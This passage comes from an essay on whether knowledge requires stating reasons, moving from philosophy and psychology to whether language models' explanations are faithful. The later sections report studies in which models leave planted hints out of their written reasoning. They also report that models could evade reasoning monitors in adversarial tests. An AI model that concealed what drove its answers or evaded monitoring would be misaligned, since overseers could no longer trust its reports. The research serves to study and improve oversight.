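- Are there good reasons for the diagnosis? The man's left calf is swollen, his pulse is fast, and he took a twelve-hour flight two days ago. These facts support the diagnosis even if Ruth has not noticed them.
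- Does she respond to them? If she does, she believes there is a clot because of the calf, the pulse and the flight, and without them she would have looked for something else.
- Can she state them? She can if, when a student asks why she suspects a clot, she is able to list the three facts.
- Are the reasons she states the ones that moved her? Perhaps she missed a clot last week and has suspected one in every breathless patient since. If she now writes "swollen calf, fast pulse, recent flight" in the notes, she gives excellent reasons that had nothing to do with her verdict, so her explanation is not faithful.

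An experienced nurse may respond to a patient's colour without being able to say what she noticed. A student who copied the diagnosis from the chart may recite all the right reasons. If Ruth admits that she thought of a clot because she missed one last week, her explanation is faithful, but it doesn't justify the diagnosis.

A fact can affect someone without being a reason they respond to. Edmund's drunkenness, for example, can stop him skating without being his reason for stopping. One sign of the difference is whether Ruth adjusts her confidence when she learns more. If the man mentions that a wasp stung his calf that morning, the swelling no longer supports her diagnosis, and she should become less confident. If she doesn't, the swelling may have triggered her belief without being a reason for it.

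### The parrot that says "red"

Wilfrid Sellars gave the best-known argument for a rational condition on knowledge in "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" (1956). He argued that when we say someone knows something, we place her state in what he called the logical space of reasons, where people justify what they say, rather than just describing it. On his view, even a simple report such as "This is green" expresses knowledge only if the speaker reliably says it when green things are present and knows that she is reliable.

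This seems to make learning impossible. A child could find out that her colour reports are reliable only from many past observations, and none of those would have been knowledge unless she already knew she was reliable. Sellars replied that the earlier reports need not have been knowledge when she made them. Once she understands enough about colours and seeing, she can remember those occasions and treat them as evidence. His reply avoids the circle, but it implies that a small child who correctly says "green" doesn't yet know that the thing is green.

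Brandom, who develops Sellars's view, imagines a parrot trained to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as accurate as any person, but Brandom classes it with thermostats and land mines, which also respond reliably to their surroundings. A person who calls a tomato red commits herself to its being coloured, not green, and perhaps ripe. She can also withdraw the claim when someone points out a red lamp above the table. The parrot does not treat anything as following from its noise, so Brandom denies that it has the concept of red.

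This account of what the parrot lacks is persuasive, but it concerns what follows from a claim, not whether the speaker needs grounds for it. The chicken-sexer who calls a chick male understands that it will never lay eggs, so he grasps the consequences of what he says even though he can't explain how he can tell. The parrot example therefore shows that a knower must have a thought with consequences, which is close to versatility, but not that she must also have reasons for the thought.

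Brandom connects the two through the practice of making claims. People can treat one another's reports as premises only if somebody is prepared to defend them, so a community in which nobody could ever justify anything would not be making claims. But within such a practice, people normally accept a report until someone gives a reason to doubt it, so Ruth does not need to prepare a defence of everything she tells her patients. This makes the demand for reasons much easier to meet, but the demand then falls on the community more than on each knower.

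### Speaking for a reason

Michael Dummett, a British philosopher of language, reached a similar condition by thinking about speech. People speak for purposes, and he held that nobody can have a purpose in doing something without knowing something about what they are doing and its likely effects. In his view, speaking therefore takes more than practical ability. Tsai's *Can, or Should, Dummett Solve the Delivery Problem?* quotes his remark that "one may be able to do something without knowing how one does it". A swimmer can cross a pool without knowing how she swims. But if Ruth did not know what "clot" means, she could not use the word to warn her patient.

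Heck (2006), in *Reason and Language*, shows how much ordinary conversation depends on this. In an example adapted from Paul Grice, a professor writes to an admissions committee saying only that Mr Jones is punctual and has excellent penmanship. The committee concludes that the professor thinks little of Jones as a student. It does so by asking why anyone would write only that, which makes sense to ask only if the professor chose his words for a reason. Grice thought the professor must want the committee to draw this conclusion. Heck disagrees, because someone may have forced the professor to write, and he may be hoping that the letter will do no harm. The committee can still work out what he thinks, as people can from anything else he does on purpose.

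Heck then asks what speakers must know for their words to be open to this kind of explanation. Heck imagines beings who simply intend to tell each other things. They make sounds that affect their listeners, but neither speakers nor listeners are aware of the sounds, so to them it seems like telepathy. People are not like this. Someone who thinks "livid" means flushed, when it means pale, will call a red-faced man livid, and we can explain her mistake by her false belief about the word. Heck concludes that people's ability to use their language depends on conscious beliefs about what its sentences mean.

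Beliefs can be "conscious" in this sense without anyone rehearsing them. Heck gives the example of a person who goes to the fridge while thinking about something else. The person opens it because he wants a beer and believes there is one inside, and this explanation is right even though no such reasoning went through his head. Heck adds that the explanation may require that the person could become aware of his reasons. In the same way, Ruth can respond to the swollen calf without saying to herself, "His calf is swollen, so it may be a clot."

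Waights Hickman argues that some of what speakers know does not even require awareness. She calls such knowledge implicit, meaning that a person can use it as a reason but can't put it into words. Part of her argument uses a principle that John Hawthorne and Jason Stanley defend, that acting on something one does not know is a fault in practical reasoning. If people's reasons for choosing their words are facts about meaning that they do not know, then every speaker is irrational in one respect. It is more plausible that they know the facts without being able to state them. Many people who say "if I were you" could not explain the subjunctive. She mentions that a standard guide to English usage has three pages on it, and that the main historical work on English syntax has 156.

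An opponent can reply that grammatical facts only cause what people say and are never their reasons for saying it, so the principle about practical reasoning would not apply. Waights Hickman needs cases in which the facts are reasons, like David's choice of "regalo". Such cases are easier to find for single words than for rules of grammar.

Dummett denied that a speaker could state everything she knows about meaning, because she would have to state it in some language, and her mastery of that language would still need explaining. He therefore called the knowledge implicit, but he never explained to his own satisfaction how a speaker draws on implicit knowledge when she needs it. Tsai thinks the problem disappears because people communicate without such knowledge. A listener understands that someone who praises "a nice derangement of epitaphs" means a nice arrangement of epithets, although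 no theory of what the words mean would give her that interpretation. The example shows that knowing what words mean is not enough for understanding people. It is weaker evidence that such knowledge is unnecessary, because the listener corrects the mistake partly by knowing what "derangement" and "epitaphs" mean and seeing that the speaker can't have meant that.

### Whether a knower must know that she knows

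Andrea Kern's *Sources of Knowledge* (German 2006, English 2017) sets a much stronger condition. Kern regards knowledge as the exercise of a rational capacity that its owner understands and uses as a capacity for knowledge. When all goes well, the capacity gives its owner a ground that guarantees the truth of her belief. For instance, someone can see that there is a tree in the courtyard only if there is one. She is also aware of how she knows, so on Kern's view she knows that she knows.

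Kern takes her main argument from Kant. *Kern on Knowledge and Fallible Capacity* (Longworth, 2018) explains it using the example of a clock. A clock's purpose is to tell the time, but only its maker has any conception of that purpose. Suppose God or nature had likewise built people to form certain beliefs for a purpose they had no conception of. A person could then report only that she was unable to think otherwise. Her judgements would just happen to her, and she could not regard them as correct or incorrect. Kern concludes that having a capacity for knowledge requires using the concept of knowledge.

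Longworth accepts that someone who can step back and assess her own judgements needs some idea of what they are supposed to achieve, or her thinking would be unstable. He sees less reason to believe that every knower can step back in this way. He is also puzzled by Kern's claim that exercising a rational capacity always expresses a decision about what it would be right to do. Skiing down a slope may fit this description, but a person who hears a sentence in her own language understands it whether or not she chooses to.

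Kern holds that people acquire rational capacities by practice, which raises a further difficulty. Practice seems to require that the learner already knows what doing the thing properly involves, so a child would need a capacity for knowledge in order to acquire one. Kern answers that the child at first depends on the knowledge of an adult whose example she follows, and in this dependent way already exercises the capacity she is acquiring. Longworth finds this answer viable, but he is less sure that practice is the only way to acquire the capacity, since it seems possible that an exact copy of an adult would have it without ever having practised.

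Two other critics doubt that knowledge has to be as perfect as Kern makes it. Kern argues that if a competence can fail even in suitable conditions, its successes are a matter of luck. Hazlett (2017), in his review of *Sources of Knowledge*, replies that expert shooters may hit the target nine times out of ten in ideal conditions, and nobody would call their hits mere luck. Bakhurst (2018), in *Trouble with Knowledge*, is more sympathetic to Kern, but finds it misleading to call knowledge a "perfect" exercise of a capacity, because an exercise can succeed without being perfect, and he suggests "adequate" instead. "Adequate" fits medicine much better, since even the best doctors misread some patients who have all the usual signs.

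Hazlett also points out that Kern's account rules out knowledge in animals and children, and in most adults most of the time. Many philosophers who put a rational condition on knowledge require only that a person be able to justify what she knows or have evidence for it in mind. Kern also requires her to be aware of the capacity she is using. Kern's argument best supports a claim about adults who examine their own beliefs, and Sosa's notion of reflective knowledge already covers that case without denying knowledge to everyone else.

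### Small children, animals and a tortoise

A two-year-old who watches the dog go behind the sofa seems to know where it is, though she can't give a reason for thinking so. One reply in defense of the rational condition, Kern's, is that the child does not yet fully have the capacity for knowledge. A child without the concept of a badger, for example, cannot say "I know there's a badger over there because I see one." Bakhurst responds that the missing concept can't be what matters, because an adult's capacity for knowledge isn't defective just because he has never heard of badgers. The difference must be that the child can't yet use explanations of this form at all.

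A defender of the rational condition can also grant that the child knows and say that she has a reason she cannot state. Waights Hickman observes that if animals and infants know things, only other people can put their reasons into words. The child goes to the sofa because the dog went behind it, and if she sees the dog run into the kitchen, she will go there instead. This preserves the rational condition by separating responding to a reason from stating it. But it also weakens the condition, and the defender has to explain why a thermostat, which also adjusts to changes, does not satisfy it. Evans's contrast between the rat and the poisoner suggests an answer, because the child's response varies with what she wants. If she is afraid of the dog, she will respond to the same sight by going the other way.

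Lewis Carroll published a different kind of objection in 1895, as a conversation between Achilles and a tortoise about a triangle:

1. Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
2. Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
3. So the two sides are equal to each other.

The tortoise accepts 1 and 2 but asks why he should accept 3. Achilles says that if 1 and 2 are true, 3 must be true. The tortoise agrees, has Achilles write this down as another premise, and asks again why he should accept 3. Achilles then adds that if 1, 2 and the new premise are all true, 3 must be true. The tortoise accepts that too but repeats his question, so Achilles has to keep adding premises forever.

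Ruth could get into the same trouble with a stubborn student. He accepts that the calf is swollen, the pulse is fast and the flight was long, but he won't conclude that a clot is likely. She can add that patients with these signs often have clots, which is useful if he didn't know it. If he accepts this too and still draws no conclusion, another premise won't help, because he is failing to draw conclusions from what he already accepts. As in Ryle's regress about skill, at some point he has to act without consulting a further premise, in this case by drawing the conclusion.

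Carroll's story shows that the steps in good reasoning can't all rest on reasons the reasoner has stated, but hardly anyone needs to claim that they do. A defender of the rational condition can require only that a person be able to defend any step that somebody has real grounds to question. Even then, responding to reasons is more basic than stating them, because stating reasons achieves nothing for someone who can't draw a conclusion from them.

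### Managers who could not explain themselves

Many skilled people are bad at explaining what they do. In *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, Berry and Broadbent (1984) found that practice at running the imaginary sugar factory described earlier did not help volunteers explain it, and that those who controlled the factory better tended to do worse on the written questions. Some psychologists took this as a sign that people have two competing ways of learning, only one of which they can report.

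Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, offered a simpler explanation. The factory has twelve possible levels of production and twelve possible workforces, so there are 144 combinations to learn about. Apart from random error, a manager who reaches the target of 9,000 tons can stay there by hiring 900 workers every time, and so keeps seeing the same combination. A bad manager sees many more of them. The questions were about what would happen under various combinations, such as hiring 900 workers when production stood at 6,000 tons, and a good manager may never have encountered these.

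To test this, the researchers had 38 students at the University of Bonn run the factory for two blocks of 30 rounds and then answer 12 questions. The students hit the target of 8,000 to 10,000 tons in about eight rounds of the first block and nine of the second, compared with about four per block expected from random choices. On average they answered 5 questions correctly, compared with about 3 expected from guessing. Across two experiments, as the researchers had predicted, people who controlled the factory better had met fewer combinations, and people who had met more combinations answered the questions better. The pattern held only under certain conditions. For instance, someone who works out the underlying rule should do well at both tasks.

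So the students knew something about how the factory worked, though they were not brilliant managers, and they scored poorly on the questions partly because they were asked about situations they had not seen. Still, a gap between doing and explaining remains. Dienes and Berry (1997), who reviewed this research along with studies like Reber's, said cautiously that people could not freely describe their decisions or fully state the rules. The caution matters because a tester who asks only one open question may conclude that someone has no reasons to give, when a question about a particular case would have brought some out.

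### Explaining the wrong cause

The managers had little to say about how they did it, but people can also explain themselves fluently and be wrong. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 passers-by at a stall which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the researchers asked directly whether position had made a difference, nearly everyone denied it, often with a worried look.

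In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which the researchers had chosen to influence later answers. Students who had learned "ocean-moon", for instance, were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. The pairs raised the share of such answers from 10% to 20% on average. The students could remember the pairs, but they gave other reasons for their answers, such as "My mother uses Tide."

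Some of those explanations may have been true. If 10% of students would have named the expected word anyway, then about half of those who named it did not need the word pairs, and no one can tell which half. When the researchers asked about the word pairs directly, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably affected them. But these reports were too low for some words, where nobody reported an influence, and too high for another, where 2.44 times as many students reported an influence as the pairs had probably affected.

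Norman Maier had found something similar in 1931. He hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When they were stuck, he wandered past and set one cord swinging. They usually tied a weight to a cord within 45 seconds and swung it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. One participant, a psychology professor, said he had pictured monkeys swinging from trees. Maier also gave some people a useless hint first, by twirling a weight on a cord. They all credited the useless hint and denied that the real one had helped.

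Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour mostly by asking what would plausibly have caused it, as an outsider might. Their best evidence comes from Bibb Latané and John Darley's experiments on emergencies, in which people were less likely to help when others were present but insisted that the others had made no difference. Outsiders who only heard the experiments described also expected no effect. If the participants had been able to observe what influenced them, they should have identified it more accurately than the outsiders did. On this account, people are often right about themselves, but only because the real cause happens to be plausible.

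The conclusion is broader than the evidence for it. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they add that their own guesses about what would influence people were no better. Critics complained that they had never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report, and a reanalysis of one of Nisbett's later studies found evidence of some access. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking case does not discredit introspection, because it tests whether people know what caused their decision process, not whether they know the process itself. A shopper who knows that she chose a pair because it felt softer, but not that it felt softer because she touched it last, would be giving a faithful but incomplete explanation.

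That defence does not work for people who explain a choice they never made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, complained that no experimental programme had followed up Nisbett and Wilson's famous article. Their method, which they call choice blindness, first appeared in a 2005 experiment with 120 people. The experimenter held up two photographs of faces, the participant pointed to the one they found more attractive, and the experimenter handed it over and asked why. Each participant saw fifteen pairs, and on three of them the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

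Participants noticed the swap at once in only 13% of cases, and in at most 26% counting suspicions they voiced later. In the other cases, they explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down. Some praised a feature, such as earrings, that the face they had chosen didn't have. The researchers found very few differences in wording between these explanations and explanations of real choices.

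A participant who praises the earrings cannot be giving the reason for her original choice. Explanations of real choices may still be accurate, since two explanations can sound alike even when one comes from memory and the other from looking at the photograph. But a listener can't tell them apart, and apparently the speaker often can't either. Participants picked these faces within seconds, and nothing depended on their choices. Ruth, who has spent an hour with her patient and taken notes throughout, is in a better position to remember what she relied on.

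### Trusting an expert who cannot explain

If people explain their judgements so unreliably, another way of deciding when to trust them would help. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) agreed on two conditions for trusting expert intuition. The environment must be regular enough to contain signs of what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice and feedback to learn those signs. The two had expected to disagree, because Daniel Kahneman had studied errors of intuitive judgement and Gary Klein had studied experts, such as firefighters, whose intuitions save lives.

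They discuss nurses who cared for premature babies and could recognise a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but at first could not say how. Researchers went through particular cases with them and identified a range of signs, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. So the nurses had been responding to good reasons, and with help they could state some of them. A hospital that trusted only judgements with a ready explanation would have ignored the nurses.

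Kahneman had a very different experience as a young officer in the Israeli army. He and his colleagues watched candidates for officer training tackle a group exercise and felt sure they could tell who would make a good leader. Later results showed that their predictions were almost worthless, yet they felt just as sure about the next group. Kahneman and Klein therefore warn that an expert's confidence is not a reliable sign that she is right.

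Ruth's hunch deserves more trust if clots have recognisable early signs and if she learns how her patients turn out. An emergency doctor who sends patients to other wards and never hears about them again gets plenty of practice but almost no feedback, so twenty years of experience may have made her more confident without making her more accurate. Neither condition requires Ruth to explain her hunch. Her colleagues can check both themselves, and can then have good reasons to trust her even if she can't tell them her own.

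### What a knower needs

Knowledge takes more than the existence of good reasons, since the swollen calf would support Ruth's diagnosis even if she had guessed. The philosophical arguments best support requiring her to respond to good reasons. Dummett, Heck and Waights Hickman need this condition for their accounts of speech, and Carroll's tortoise shows what goes wrong without it. Reliabilists will still deny that all knowledge requires it, and the chicken-sexer is their best case. The case of the nurses suggests a partial answer, because what looks like reliability without reasons may be a response to reasons that nobody has yet put into words.

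Being able to state reasons matters for other purposes. Ruth needs this ability to teach students, to persuade a colleague who disagrees, and to let him find her mistake if she has made one. Plato's statesmen, who could not make others like themselves, lacked a similar ability. The arguments of Sellars and Brandom show why a community needs members who can state their reasons, but the cases of the sugar factory and the nurses count against requiring this of everyone who knows something.

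None of the philosophers gives a good argument that a knower must also explain herself faithfully. If Ruth relied on the calf and later sincerely credits the pulse, she still knew that there was a clot. The experiments cast most doubt on whether people's explanations are faithful, and they make a fluent explanation poor evidence of what moved the person who gives it. They do not show that people generally fail to respond to good reasons, since the four pairs of stockings were identical and there was no good reason to prefer one. Rather than ask Ruth whether the flight influenced her, a colleague would do better to give her two sets of case notes, some weeks apart, that differ only in whether the patient had been on a plane.

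## Whether the reasons learned systems give are their own

Ruth's explanation might not have matched what led her to a verdict, so her colleague had to compare her verdicts on two sets of notes. This worry is greater with a language model, because developers train it to predict text that includes doctors' notes, worked solutions and many other passages in which people explain themselves. A model can learn what an explanation for diagnosing a blood clot looks like whether or not it also learns to recognise clots.

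An explanation is weaker evidence of understanding the more often someone without understanding could have produced it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95% of students who understand a concept can define it well, and so can 10% of those who don't, because they have memorised the definition. If a teacher thinks a student is 50% likely to understand the concept, a good definition should raise her estimate to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.10), or about 90%. Now suppose that 95% of language models that can use the concept can define it well, and so can 90% of those that can't. A good definition from a model should then raise a 50% estimate only to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%. To find out which case real models resemble, researchers have asked them to use the concepts they define.

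### Defining a concept and misapplying it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o could explain clearly what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, but supplied words that did not rhyme when asked to write in one. When asked whether the words rhymed, it answered that they didn't. The paper calls this "potemkin understanding", after the sham villages Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

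Their definition starts from how exams work for people. An interpretation of a concept is a rule, f, that sorts every relevant example into valid and invalid, and f* is the correct one. People misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, for instance, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. An examiner can therefore use a small set of questions, S, that exposes all the usual misunderstandings. Mancoridis and colleagues call S a keystone if it is a minimal set for which this holds:

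if f is a human interpretation and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A model has potemkin understanding of a concept if it correctly answers every question in a set that people get entirely right only when they understand the concept, but still misunderstands the concept. It must then be wrong in a way that people are not. An exam written for people is a valid test of a model's understanding only if models misunderstand things in the same ways as people.

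The researchers gave seven models 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and used a correct definition as the initial test of understanding. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then asked each model to classify examples, write new ones and edit existing ones for the concepts it had defined correctly. The models failed at about 40% of the writing and editing tasks and misclassified just over a quarter of the examples. The researchers report the classification failure rate as 0.55 because they doubled the error rate so that guessing would score 1.

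Critics have objected to the study's assumptions about people. Students sometimes memorise definitions they can't apply, and the researchers did not give people the same tasks to see how often this happens. They print examples of mistakes that they think no one who understood the concept would make, but the examples don't show how common such mistakes are. Some of the right answers were also matters of judgement, because experts had to decide which psychological biases appeared in posts from an internet forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns against holding models to standards that people would not meet, and without a human score it is unclear how far this study does so.

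Another test in the study does not need a human score. The researchers asked a model to write something that was, or was not, an example of a concept, and then asked the same model in a separate conversation whether it was one. On a scale where 0 means no disagreement and 1 means no better than guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64. It contradicted itself about a third of the time, so it was not applying a single rule, whichever answer was wrong. o3-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, scored only 0.03. Such incoherence was common among models of 2024 and early 2025, but some had very little of it.

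Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, ran similar checks on ten mostly newer models with 491 concepts. On their scale, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the models scored 0.89 when confirming a single valid example of their own and 0.60 when confirming a list of examples. In medical cases where doctors had confirmed that AI models made mistakes, the more consistent models repeated more of those mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for how well the models did on medical exam questions.

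This pattern appeared in comparisons between models, but within a single model, greater consistency on a concept did not predict more mistakes about it. With so few models, the result doesn't show that consistency causes mistakes. A model that tends to approve whatever it reads would both agree with itself and miss errors, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that their tests do not fully separate this tendency from real consistency. A model that endorses its own explanation is therefore in much the same position as Roxanne, who checked her fuel gauge against itself.

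### The schoolbook account of 36 + 59

Researchers can sometimes compare a model's explanation with what happened inside it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how one of the company's smaller models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path through the network estimates the rough size of the total, while a parallel path works out its last digit. If, say, the estimate puts the total between 88 and 97 and the last digit is 5, only 95 fits. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the standard school method of carrying the 1.

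Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do sums internally without such guidance. If so, it learned the explanation and the method separately, and nothing in training made them match. People who have done sums for years may also answer from a feel for numbers and recite the school method when asked how they did it, so a model may differ from them mainly in how many explanations it can give.

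The same model's explanations were sometimes faithful. When it worked out the square root of 0.64, the researchers found internal activity that represented the step given in its explanation, taking the square root of 64. When it had to give the cosine of a large number, its explanation described a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote intermediate steps that led to the hinted answer.

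Anthropic's method captures only part of what a model computes, even for short questions. Finding no trace of the cosine calculation is therefore weaker evidence than the addition result, where the researchers found that the model used a different method. Changing a step gives even better evidence. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model represented Texas internally before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced Texas with California inside the network, the answer became "Sacramento". If the model had explained that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, it would have cited a step that its answer depended on.

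### Planting a hint

Tracing a model's computation takes hours even for short questions, so most researchers test faithfulness by planting a cause of their own. Miles Turpin and colleagues used the method on earlier models in 2023, and Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, applied it to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before they answer. The test has four steps:

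1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question. Suppose it answers A.
2. Ask again, but add a hint that points to another answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B."
3. Keep only the questions on which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether its written reasoning acknowledges that the hint made the difference.

Only the hint changed, so it probably caused the switch. The tester therefore knows one real cause of the answer without knowing the others. Chua and Evans had another model do the checking in the last step and told it not to count reasoning that merely repeated the hint.

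A model given no hint correctly chose the Mississippian culture when asked which Native American culture was known as the temple-mound builders. When the question included a professor's opinion favouring the Hohokam, one response noted that the Mississippian culture seemed to fit best but deferred to the professor. Another response asserted that the Hohokam were associated with temple mounds and never mentioned the professor.

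Chua and Evans report how often each reasoning model acknowledged the hint when its answer switched. The last column gives the best result among the ordinary models they tested:

| Hint | Qwen | Gemini | DeepSeek-R1 | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| A black square beside the hinted answer | 17% | 35% | 25% | 3% |
| A long argument for the hinted answer | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
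| An answer inserted as if the model had already given it | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?" | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% |

The reasoning models acknowledged the influence of the professor's opinion much more often than the ordinary ones did. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 59% of cases, compared with 7% for an ordinary model built on the same base. But the reasoning models often left out other hints, and no model acknowledged that it had changed its answer because the user questioned it. In a similar test in 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 usually left out the hints they had used.

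In some of these cases, the hint may not have caused the switch, so a model that didn't mention it left nothing out. The models changed their answers 1% to 5% of the time for other reasons, such as small differences in wording, while the hints typically moved the reasoning models' answers 10% to 30% of the time. So anywhere from almost none to half of the switches (5% out of 10%) might have happened without the hint. The same problem affected Nisbett and Wilson's students, some of whom would have named Tide without the word pairs. But it can't explain rates of mention near zero, because a faithful model would still have mentioned the hint in at least half of the switches.

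Training may explain why ordinary models did worse. Developers usually adjust them with a reward model, a program that scores whole responses by how much people are likely to prefer them. The reward model is given only the response to the hinted question, so it cannot detect that the answer has changed and may score an honest remark about the professor as confusion. DeepSeek's developers, by contrast, rewarded R1 mainly for correct final answers, regardless of its reasoning. Chua and Evans could not examine the companies' own reward models, so they had GPT-4o score pairs of responses. It strongly preferred the ones that left out the hint. This indirect evidence suggests that training a model to give explanations people like can make those explanations less faithful.

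The test can show that an explanation leaves out a cause, but not that it is complete. A model that mentions the professor may leave out everything else that affected its answer. The hints are also artificial, as Chua and Evans point out. A hospital could run a more realistic version by adding a patient's postcode or the name of a drug company to its case notes and, when an assistant's advice changes, checking whether its explanation mentions the added detail.

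### Written reasoning as evidence

A model's written reasoning may also be part of how it reaches the answer. To find out, testers change the reasoning instead of the question. They cut it short, reword it or insert a mistake halfway, then let the model finish. If a mistake in the third step never affects the answer, the answer didn't depend on that step. *Lie to Me* (2026) surveys these tests and reports that how faithful the reasoning is depends on the task and how the reasoning is built up, as well as the model.

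METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argued in 2025 that written reasoning can be very informative even though models fail the hint tests. A model can adopt a professor's opinion without writing anything about it. But if a problem is too hard for the model to solve without writing out steps, much of the working has to appear in the text. Similarly, someone doing a long multiplication can keep quiet about why she wants the answer, but will find it hard to get the answer without writing down any intermediate figures. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence about complicated steps that a model can't do internally than about simple influences on it.

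This matters to developers, who use people and other models to monitor written reasoning for signs that a system is about to do something it shouldn't. Mostly faithful reasoning can still be hard to monitor if it leaves out the one fact the monitor needs. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessors. Gizmodo quoted the company as calling the change a "substantial decrease". OpenAI found that models of Astra's class could evade its monitors in adversarial tests, mostly when testers had told them to. It had seen no evidence of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text, and it found Astra less likely overall to break safety restrictions than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

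These findings concern what the model can do under instruction, and they don't show that its everyday reasoning is misleading. But they do mean that harmless-looking reasoning gives a monitor weaker evidence that a model isn't planning harm, since a model that is planning harm could write the same reasoning. Similarly, a definition proves little about understanding if a model without understanding could also give it.

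### Models that describe themselves

Other experiments suggest that models can describe themselves accurately without copying anyone's explanation. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which it always chose the riskier option. The examples never described the choices as risky. When asked for a word to describe its attitude to risk, the model gave answers such as "bold", while a model trained on safe choices gave answers such as "cautious". Models trained on insecure code also rated their own code as less secure.

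No one had written a description of these particular models for them to imitate. But training may have made them generally bold, so that they both took risks and called themselves bold without any access to why they made their choices. Similarly, a person who has adopted a swaggering manner might describe himself correctly without having observed himself.

One way to test for something closer to introspection is to compare a model with an observer that has the same evidence. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict features of its own behaviour in imaginary situations, and trained a second model on the same records of the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted itself better than the second did, which suggests that its self-predictions didn't come only from learning those records. When the researchers changed the first model's behaviour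 by further training, its predictions changed too.

Binder and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to information about themselves, although the models succeeded only on simple tasks. The result is good evidence that a model can know things about its own behaviour that an outsider with the same records would miss. But a model could do this by partly running through the situation it is asked about, much as a diner can say what she would order by reading the menu and noticing what appeals to her. She may predict her order correctly without knowing that the dish's position on the page influenced her, and a model may likewise predict its behaviour without knowing what influences it.

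Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested reports on internal states more directly in 2025. He recorded the pattern of a model's internal activity that went with a concept, added it during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. The best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and named the concept in only about 20% of trials at the most favourable setting, but rarely reported one when he had added nothing. The concept appeared nowhere in the conversation, so the model could not have inferred it from the text.

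In a further experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word into a model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to write that word. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. When Lindsey had also added the matching concept to the model's earlier activity, it more often answered that the word was intentional and produced a made-up reason for it. Its answers apparently depended on its earlier activity and not only on the text, whereas people who defended photographs they had not chosen did not draw on their earlier state in this way. But the model's explanation was still false, because Lindsey had supplied both the word and the intention.

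A model's statements about what it knows, even a plain "I don't know", can partly reflect how familiar something is to it. In the Claude model that Anthropic studied, declining to answer was the default, and an internal signal for familiar names switched this default off. The model answered a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declined one about an unknown "Michael Batkin". When the researchers artificially activated the signal for a known answer, the model claimed that Batkin played chess. The default can also be wrongly switched off without intervention, when the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person.

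*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (July 2026), offers an account of which internal states a model can report. Its title comes from the global workspace theory of the brain, in which a small part of what the brain processes becomes widely available for speech and deliberate reasoning, while the rest stays automatic. Bownds (2026), in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, explains that the researchers built a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which measures how each pattern of internal activity affects what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts. The tool picks out concepts that the model is ready to put into words, even if it never does so in the conversation at hand. The researchers call these patterns the J-space and argue that it plays a role like the brain's workspace.

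*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) is a commentary on the researchers' report by two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory. They locate the reportable patterns in a band of the model's middle layers. The researchers revised their report partly in response to the two neuroscientists' questions, so the commentary is not a wholly independent check. Whether a model with such a workspace would be conscious is a further question, and answering it would not show whether the model's explanations are faithful.

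If Gurnee and colleagues are right, their distinction between states a model can report and states it can't could help explain the model's account of the sum. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares reportable states to a person's plan to go shopping, and the rest to the adjustments that keep her upright. The parallel estimates that produce 95 may be like those adjustments. If so, the model could not report them when asked for its method, and would describe the one taught in school instead. Researchers could test this by checking whether the estimates appear in the J-space, and whether models explain themselves more faithfully when the relevant steps appear there. Even then, a model asked for its method may leave out states that it can put into words.

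### Proofs that a machine can check

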